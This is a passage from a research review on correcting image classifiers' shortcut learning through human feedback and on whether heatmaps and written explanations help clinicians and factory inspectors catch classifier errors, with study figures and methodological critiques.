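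A plant biologist looked at the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for the model's answer. The team turned this rule into a mask for every image and retrained the model with a version of Ross's loss that penalises sensitivity in the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. They tested both models on the original images and on versions with the background replaced.

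| Background of the test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

(Accuracy here is the average for the two classes, so guessing gives 50%.)

The correction improved the model's answers on images with changed backgrounds, as well as its heatmap. With the second replacement, the original model did no better than guessing, while the corrected one was right more than 80% of the time. The original model would still be more accurate on plates prepared exactly like the training ones. But if the accuracies in the table held, the corrected model would give more right answers overall once about 40% of the images had the first kind of changed background, or about 11% had the second kind.

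The replaced backgrounds are artificial, so the experiment does not show how either model would perform in a field or another laboratory. The same correction partly failed on ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, where accuracy fell from 89% to 87% and the model still used the background to some extent. The corrected hyperspectral model relied mainly on wavelengths beyond the visible range, which a colour photograph doesn't record. Stopping a model from using the agar helps only if the image of the leaf contains enough evidence to classify it without the agar.

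### Developers who redrew the heatmaps

A program supplied the marks in these tests, following at most one rule from an expert. In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023), 12 people with experience building image classifiers corrected heatmaps themselves. Their tool, DeepFuse, groups pictures by the objects the heatmap highlights, so that a developer can reject many bad heatmaps at once. It then suggests an outline of the region the classifier should have used, which the developer can accept or redraw. Retraining penalises both wrong labels and heatmaps that don't match the outlines.

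The classifier labeled people in photographs as men or women. The team had added a green star to the corner of a third of the men's photographs in the training set. In the photographs used for corrections and in the test photographs, the star appeared in every photograph of a woman and in none of a man. Participants spent about 25 minutes on their corrections and came back the next day to inspect the retrained model.

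| Model | Test accuracy | Heatmaps judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Retrained on labels only | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| Retrained on labels and corrected heatmaps (average of 12) | 82.95% | 89.55% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary retraining. The heatmap corrections added about four points, and all 12 corrected models beat the model retrained on labels only. However, that comparison model appears to come from a single training run, and if that run scored unusually low, every participant's corrections would seem more effective than they were.

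The test photographs create a larger problem, because a classifier that had learned the reverse shortcut, that a star means a woman, would have scored 100% on them. The photographs that participants corrected had the same pattern, so retraining could have taught the models this shortcut. The accuracy figures therefore cannot show that the models had stopped relying on the star. Photographs without stars, on which the original model was about 74% accurate, would be a better test.

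Half the participants also pointed out that people may disagree about which part of an image a model should use. The answer was fairly clear in this task, since the model should use the person in the photograph rather than the star. It would be less clear on a chest X-ray, where correcting the heatmap takes medical knowledge.

### Removing a concept from the whole model

Drawing outlines takes time for every picture. If the model's reasons are a list of named concepts, a person can delete a bad one for all later pictures with a single click. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how to add such a list to a finished network:

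1. For each concept, collect pictures with and without it, and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two groups. A model trained on pictures and text can supply this direction from the concept's name instead.
2. Score each new picture along every concept's direction.
3. Train a simple layer that gives each concept a weight for each class and adds up the weighted scores.

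Setting a concept's weight to zero changes the model permanently, while correcting a concept's value changes the answer for only one picture. Suppose every picture of a table in the training set also contains a dog, and the model recognizes tables using weights of 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "wood" and 0.1 for "legs". Setting the "dog" weight to zero reduces the total to 0.4, so the model may miss tables because its evidence for them is too weak. Multiplying the remaining weights by 2.5 restores the total to 1, with 0.75 for "wood" and 0.25 for "legs".

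In ten tasks of this kind, removing the misleading concept raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and also rescaling the other weights raised it to 75.0%. Retraining on images like those in the test reached 85.9%, but that requires having such images.

In those ten tasks, the researchers knew which concept to remove. They then asked 30 volunteers, mainly machine-learning practitioners and researchers, to find the misleading concepts in nine tasks. In one task, every training picture of a keyboard had a cat in it, but none of the test pictures did. For each task, the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. They didn't know what was wrong with the training pictures, and they saw no accuracy figures until the end.

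| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Same number of concepts removed at random | 60.4% |
| Concepts chosen by people | 71.9% |
| Concepts chosen using the test answers | 74.0% |
| Retraining on pictures like the test ones | 82.4% |

People removed between three and four concepts per task and took about 34 seconds. All 30 people raised the model's average performance over the nine tasks, although only eight improved it in every task. Removing concepts at random made the model slightly worse, so the gain came from which concepts people chose to remove, not just from using fewer concepts.

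This is better evidence than the heatmap studies that people's own corrections can improve a model's answers on new pictures, because the test pictures did not contain the shortcut. However, the accuracy figures cover only the affected class, so they would not show whether an edit made the model wrongly label other images as keyboards. Recognizing that a cat is irrelevant to identifying a keyboard also takes no special knowledge, so the result may not extend to corrections that require expertise.

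Converting a network this way can also reduce its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recovered most of the loss, reaching 68.0%, by adding a second path from the network's internal numbers directly to the label. But the shortcut can also affect the label through that path. In the ten tasks with a known misleading concept, editing the model raised accuracy by nearly six points with the extra path and by more than nine without it.

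### Storing corrections and using them again

Retraining a large model is slow, and afterwards nobody can easily see or undo what one correction did. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, avoid retraining by keeping people's concept corrections in a memory. Their system, CB2M, stores two things for each mistake: the correction, and the picture's encoding, a list of numbers from late in the network. It handles a new picture as follows:

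1. Compute the new picture's encoding.
2. Find the stored mistake with the closest encoding.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, copy the stored correction to the new picture and recompute the label.
4. Otherwise, leave the model's prediction alone.

Suppose the threshold is 5, and a user has corrected "crest" from no to yes for a cardinal photographed against the light. A new picture at a distance of 3 from that one gets the same correction automatically, while one at a distance of 8 doesn't. If the threshold is too high, pictures of birds without crests will also get the correction. The team looked for the highest threshold at which the copied corrections would not lower accuracy on labelled pictures.

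| Task | No memory | With memory | Retrained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, altered photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Odd or even digit, with one digit rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Odd or even digit, with misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

A program supplied all the corrections from the true values. The memory helped in all three tasks, but retraining helped more in two of them. The bird result is also weak evidence about new birds, because the team tested the memory on blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered versions of the same photographs the program had corrected. The memory only had to recognise a picture it had already stored, and on the figures given, it did so for roughly one picture in 20. On those pictures, the stored corrections raised the model's accuracy from 5% to 88.7%.

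In a harder test, a model trained on handwritten digits classified photographed house numbers as odd or even. Its accuracy rose from 51.0%, hardly better than guessing, to 57.3%.

The main advantage of a memory over retraining is that someone can inspect it and delete a bad entry. Until they do, one wrong correction will affect every similar picture. Steinmann and colleagues assume that people's corrections are right, but warn that a malicious user could add harmful ones.

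The same memory can help choose which pictures to send to a person, by flagging those that resemble past mistakes. On ordinary bird photographs, it separated right labels from wrong ones about as well as the classifier's confidence did. It did clearly better when each species had its own coloured patch in the corner of the training photographs and the test photographs had none. Given a random pair of test pictures, one labelled wrongly by the classifier and one labelled correctly, the memory ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 85% of the time, compared with 77% for confidence. Both methods had a few patch-free photographs to learn from. Relying on a shortcut such as the patches can therefore make a confidence threshold worse at catching the resulting mistakes.

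### Does it matter which explanations people see first?

All these methods depend on the quality of people's feedback, which may change during a session. Someone who sees many good explanations first might stop checking, and someone who sees many bad ones might start to distrust the good ones.

Earlier studies disagree about how serious this is. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system's correct answers before its errors relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw its errors first underrated it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that letting people correct a model lowered their trust in it, but the order of good and bad sessions did not affect their trust.

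Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, argue that neither study settles the question. In the first, people chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. The second measured order effects only between sessions, and only through self-reported trust. The team therefore ran two larger experiments, published in 2026, that imitate explanatory interactive learning more closely.

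Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face, with a box showing where a classifier had supposedly found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when the boxes were wrong.

In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The quality of the feedback was almost identical across the groups, whose final boxes covered an average of 76%, 76% and 75% of the true face area.

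The order in which people saw the classifier's errors had only one clear effect, which was on hard photographs where the classifier's box was wrong. The final boxes of people who had seen many errors early overlapped the wrong boxes by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Seeing the classifier fail early made people slightly less willing to follow it when they were unsure.

The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 photographs. Between the sessions, participants were falsely told that the model had been updated. In the first session, the model was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the photographs, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. In that session, participants' boxes covered 78% of the face in all three groups, and their agreement with the model did not depend on which first session they had seen. Pesenti and colleagues suggest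 that people reset their expectations when they hear that the model has changed.

The order of the pictures therefore looks like a minor problem in this task, and developers can reduce its effect further by shuffling the pictures within a session. The result may not hold for harder judgements than recognising a face. A person who is unsure whether agar matters, for example, has more reason to be swayed by how good the model has seemed so far.

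The difficulty of the photograph mattered much more than the order. In the first experiment, people's boxes covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in hard ones. If a developer penalized the model for using anything outside those boxes, the penalty would on average apply to more than a third of the face in hard photographs, teaching the model to ignore part of what it should use. The experiment had no real classifier to retrain, so it could not show how much this would hurt the model's performance.

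## Do explanations help clinicians and factory inspectors correct the classifier?

Clinicians and factory inspectors check images for a living, so they should be better than lay people at noticing when a classifier is wrong. Explanations clearly helped them in some experiments, but in others made no difference or made wrong labels more convincing.

### Heatmaps on the factory floor

The most favourable evidence comes from two experiments that compared showing people a classifier's score alone with showing them the score and a heatmap. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the first, which took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each of 48 workers had at most 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographed circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The classifier gave each board a quality score from 0 to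 100, and the researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap showing where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. They saw a similar score, again with or without a heatmap.

The main measure was balanced accuracy. In the factory, this is the average of the share of defective boards that people rejected and the share of good boards that they approved, so the 28 defective boards count as much as the 172 good ones.

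| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right labels kept | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong labels overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points among factory workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Workers took about five seconds per board and radiologists about ten per X-ray, with or without heatmaps.

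The factory classifier alone was right on 195 of the 200 boards. The published rates imply that workers who saw only the score got about 187 right, and workers with heatmaps about 197. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong label always corrects it. Because the classifier was right 39 times as often as it was wrong, workers improve on it only if they override wrong labels at more than 39 times the rate at which they override right ones. That ratio was 13 without heatmaps and about 69 with them, so checking lowered accuracy without heatmaps and raised it with them. Nobody inspected the boards without the classifier, so the experiment can't show whether workers did better with it than they would have alone.

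The override rate for wrong labels is based on only five boards. Senoner's tests account for differences between workers but not for which five mistakes the classifier made, and five other mistakes might have been harder to spot. However, of the roughly ten extra correct decisions per worker, all but about half a decision came from keeping correct labels.

A heatmap on a circuit board is unusually easy to check, because the worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether, for example, a component is missing. This kind of explanation should help, according to Fok and Weld's argument about verification, and it doesn't seem to require much experience. When Senoner's team repeated the task with online workers who had no background in manufacturing, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects found by 11.3 points, about as much as in the factory.

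The score may also have been confusing, because 85 out of 100 looks reassuring but here was a warning. Some of the heatmaps' advantage could have come from clearing up this confusion. A third group that saw only the words "defective" or "faultless" would have shown how much.

### Radiologists kept more right labels but caught no more mistakes

With heatmaps, the share of wrong labels that radiologists overrode fell from 57.7% to 50.8%, but this was again on only five images, so the fall may be due to chance. The whole gain from heatmaps came from radiologists accepting right labels they would otherwise have rejected. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) nevertheless cites this experiment as evidence that heatmaps help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones.

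That is still useful, because most of those rejections were false alarms. The table converts the published averages into mistakes per reader.

| | Lesions missed, of 7 | Healthy X-rays flagged, of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 2 | 3 |
| Radiologists, score only | 0.7 | 13.8 |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 0.7 | 9.8 |

Radiologists using heatmaps raised false alarms for about four fewer healthy patients in 43, and missed no more lesions than they did without heatmaps. The classifier alone still made the fewest mistakes in total, five compared with the radiologists' 10.5. Whether the radiologists improved on it depends on how much worse a missed lesion is than an unnecessary scan. With heatmaps, they found one more lesion than the classifier for about every five extra false alarms, a trade-off many hospitals would accept.

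When lesions are rarer, each extra lesion found comes with more false alarms. If only 2% of X-rays showed a lesion and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would raise about 40 extra false alarms for each extra lesion they found.

### Written explanations make wrong advice more persuasive

The classifier in both of those experiments was right at least 90% of the time. The one in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) was right on 70% of chest X-rays, so participants had many more mistakes to catch. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

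Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions. The classifier suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the person said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestion came with no explanation, a GradCAM heatmap, a sentence or two written by a model trained on radiologists' reports, or both the heatmap and the text. Participants believed they were using four different systems, but the same classifier produced all the suggestions.

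Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the classifier's suggestion was wrong, people who saw only the text were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only the heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. The text-only group also agreed with the classifier more often overall, on 67.3% of X-rays compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

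On average, participants still liked the text best and the heatmap least. They guessed that the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. A hospital that chose a display by asking its doctors which they preferred would probably pick text, which led to the most over-reliance.

Kayser's team also asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can be correct even when the suggestion is wrong, for instance if it accurately describes a shadow at the base of the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. The ratings therefore gave four combinations of correct or incorrect suggestions with correct or incorrect explanations.

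| | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | Encourages people to accept it | Puts people off a right answer |
| Wrong suggestion | Persuades people to accept it | Helps people notice the mistake |

In one case, the classifier wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the explanations were good enough to mislead people into agreeing. When explanations were text only, people were about ten percentage points more likely to accept a wrong suggestion if it came with a more correct explanation than if it came with none. Pictures that matched a wrong label likewise misled the bird experts in Morrison's study the most.

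When the explanation and the suggestion matched in quality, showing a heatmap with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation (another passage of the paper gives 4.3). When they didn't match, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The main tests are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, so the smaller differences are tentative.

These effects are hard to exploit, because a designer can't show good explanations only for right suggestions without already knowing which ones are right. Explanations would help if they were reliably worse when the classifier is wrong. In this study, explanations of wrong suggestions tended to be less correct, but not by enough to improve people's accuracy overall.

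Explanations also slowed people down, from 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation to 43.1 seconds with both kinds, a difference of about two hours per 1,000 X-rays.

### Heatmaps rarely expose a biased model

A classifier that has learned a shortcut repeats the same mistake, and regulators have suggested explanations as a safeguard. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes.

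Each person worked on two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Participants were randomly assigned to see the models' predictions with or without heatmaps.

| Help from the model | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
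| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the lost points, with a confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Jabbour's team conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The result is still compatible with a partial recovery, but it makes a full one very unlikely.

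The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. To use this clue, a clinician would have to recognise that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model was relying on age, and conclude that this had led to the wrong diagnosis. Pneumonia is also a plausible diagnosis in an 80-year-old, so the prediction itself would not look odd.

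Developers are in a better position than clinicians to catch this kind of fault. Each clinician in this experiment saw only three predictions from biased models, while a developer who sees bones highlighted in hundreds of X-rays can suspect a shortcut and remove it with the retraining methods described earlier.

The figures also show roughly how much bias would cancel out the AI's benefit. If the gains and losses stayed the same, AI help without heatmaps would lower average accuracy once more than about 20% of predictions were biased. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%. That difference is substantial if the estimates are right, but they are too imprecise to rely on.

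### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) introduced a classifier that names recognised signs of melanoma and marks where they appear on the skin. Dermatologists reported more confidence in their diagnoses and more trust in the system than with a classifier that gave no explanation. The added confidence and trust would not be a benefit on images where the classifier was wrong.

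Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with only the classifier's label and then with its explanation as well. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 of them, but fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

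Everyone judged the same images twice and saw the explanations only in the second round, so the design can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of a second look. The average gain was less than half an image per person, which a second look could easily produce. Showing half the dermatologists the explanations first would have solved this problem.

Eye-tracking in the same study showed that dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the classifier's label. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as greater mental effort. If so, people may prefer to agree with a classifier because it takes less effort.

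An explanation that resembles clinical reasoning can also increase clinicians' trust more than it helps them find mistakes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used three kinds of explanation for an AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. They most trusted the kind that resembled their own reasoning, though it took more effort to follow. A simpler kind let them notice errors in individual lesions, but not errors in how the AI combined the lesions into a stage.

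The format of written explanations matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists helped by a large language model did best when it set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made the radiologists more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

The bird experiment found the opposite, as showing lay people pictures of several species led them to reject more wrong labels. The pictures allowed a direct visual comparison, whereas a written list may only make the AI appear thorough. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to test that explanation.

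### Why do the results conflict?

Reviews of the medical literature also find mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. This count weights small and large studies equally, and a small study may find no effect only because it had too few participants. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reports that 76 of 87 comparisons favoured clinicians with AI over clinicians alone, but most of that benefit could come from the AI's answer rather than any explanation.

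The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of a heatmap from the effect of the AI's prediction. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction therefore added 5.2 percentage points and the heatmap 0.8, which was not significant. The three conditions came one after another, so if practice helped, 0.8 is an overestimate of the heatmap's effect. The review rated only eight of about 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

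The table compares the experiments that reported results for wrong or biased advice.

| Experiment | Wrong labels | Effect of explanations overall | Effect when the advice was wrong or biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory | 2.5% | +7.7 points | 10.5 points more overrides |
| Senoner and colleagues, X-rays | 10% | +4.7 points | 6.9 points fewer overrides |
| Kayser and colleagues | 30% | No significant difference | Text worse than heatmaps by 6.2 points |
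| Jabbour and colleagues | Biased model in half the AI cases | +1.5 points with the standard model | +2.3 points, not significant |

The classifier's error rate accounts for part of the pattern. An explanation that merely makes people accept more labels leads to better decisions when fewer of those labels are wrong, as with the dog photographs. This is consistent with the results for the radiologists in Senoner's experiment and with Kayser's result for written explanations, but not with the results from the factory, where workers with heatmaps also overrode more of the wrong labels.

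People could check the explanation more easily in the factory task than in the medical ones. A doctor shown a highlighted patch of lung must still decide whether the shadow is pneumonia, fluid or nothing. Explanations for small lung lesions fall between the two in difficulty. A heatmap can direct a radiologist to the right spot, but the spot may be hard to interpret, and when the classifier has missed a lesion, the heatmap may draw attention away from it.

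Expertise makes less difference than one might expect to how well people use explanations to correct the classifier. Online workers benefited from the factory heatmaps almost as much as experienced inspectors did, and specialist radiologists overrode only about half of the classifier's mistakes. Specialists may still use some explanations better than generalists. Most of Jabbour's participants were not radiologists, and a radiologist might have realised sooner that the heatmap was highlighting bone.

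Time pressure could also matter, because a heatmap reduces searching, which helps most when time is short. The factory workers, who had about ten seconds per image, gained the most. Radiologists had 42 seconds but used only about ten, while Kayser's participants took more than half a minute. None of these experiments varied the time limit while keeping the task the same, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

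Senoner's team also suggest that the gain in Jabbour's study may have been small because seeing biased models made clinicians distrust the standard one. Distrust can't fully explain the result, though, since the same clinicians followed the biased models closely enough to lose about ten points of accuracy.

### Test images are not patients or products

All these experiments measured people's decisions on chosen images. None measured whether patients got better treatment or how many faulty products left a factory.

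Senoner's factory experiment came closest to real work. The inspectors were on site, knew the products and used an interface modelled on their usual one. Those given heatmaps found 13% more defects than colleagues without them. This gain may not hold in production, because 14% of the test boards were defective, far more than inspectors normally see. In Epping's blood-cell data, students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when such cells were rare. Senoner's team also excluded six of the 56 workers because they did not finish in time, and a factory can't exclude its slower inspectors.

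Doctors may catch more or fewer mistakes in clinical practice than participants did in the tests. Kayser's participants judged one suggested finding at a time, while a hospital doctor has to consider everything in the image and can order another scan or ask a colleague. Those extra steps could catch many of the mistakes made in the experiments. But a doctor who has used an accurate classifier for months may check it less carefully than a volunteer who knows that the test contains errors.

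### Whose diagnosis counts as right?

An override counts as a correction only if the classifier was wrong, and experts disagree about the right answer for many medical images. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) measured how much the choice of experts matters. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis. Each student judged the X-rays twice, 28 days apart, once with a classifier and once without, in random order.

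In the session with the classifier, students chose an answer before seeing the classifier's label, confidence and heatmap, and could then change it. The heatmap always appeared with the label, so the study can't show what the heatmap contributed. It does show how the same decisions look under different definitions of a right answer.

The classifier raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002), measured against the diagnoses in the public dataset that supplied the X-rays. The team then asked a radiologist and two radiologists in training to regrade the 50 images. They graded 23 as borderline, meaning neither clearly healthy nor clearly arthritic. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the difference was not significant in the main test.

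Most of the apparent benefit came from the borderline X-rays. The classifier had been trained on labels from the same dataset, so on these X-rays it led students towards answers that were correct according to those labels but that the panel considered uncertain.

Measured over-reliance also changed. Baltay's team report it as a share of all decisions, but the table shows it as the share of wrong labels that students accepted, calculated from the team's counts.

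| Whose diagnosis counts | Images | Classifier right | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 50 | 70% | 52% |
| Panel, borderline images left out | 27 | 78% | 35% |
| Panel, borderline images count as healthy | 50 | 70% | 46% |
| Panel, borderline images count as arthritic | 50 | 60% | 52% |

The kind of mistake that students seemed to accept also depended on whether borderline knees were counted as healthy or arthritic. About 70% of the accepted mistakes were false alarms if those knees count as healthy, but all of them were missed cases of arthritis if the knees count as arthritic. A hospital would respond to these two findings in opposite ways, even though both come from the same student answers.

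The scores depend on which labels are treated as correct. Five X-rays were labeled healthy in the dataset, but the panel judged them arthritic. The classifier had predicted arthritis for three of them, so using the panel's labels changed 101 decisions to agree with it from over-reliance to justified reliance. It had predicted healthy for the other two, so 51 decisions to agree changed from justified reliance to over-reliance.

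Even the comparison between the students and the classifier reversed. Students using the classifier were less accurate than the classifier alone when judged by the dataset's diagnoses (65.3% versus 70.0%), but more accurate when judged by the panel's diagnoses of the 27 clear images (80.8% versus 77.8%). Neither score on the clear images was much better than the 77.8% that someone would have achieved by calling every knee arthritic.

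The panel's answers are not necessarily closer to the truth. Its three members often disagreed before they discussed the images. Their agreement on whether arthritis was present was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. They also tended to give higher grades than the dataset's readers, so the two groups may use different thresholds.

Disputes like these affect the figures for wrong labels most, because experiments usually include few wrong labels. In Senoner's X-ray experiment, the classifier made five mistakes, so a dispute over one of those diagnoses would change a fifth of the evidence on how often radiologists overrode wrong labels. Such disputes are less likely with the circuit boards, because inspectors can usually see whether a component is missing.
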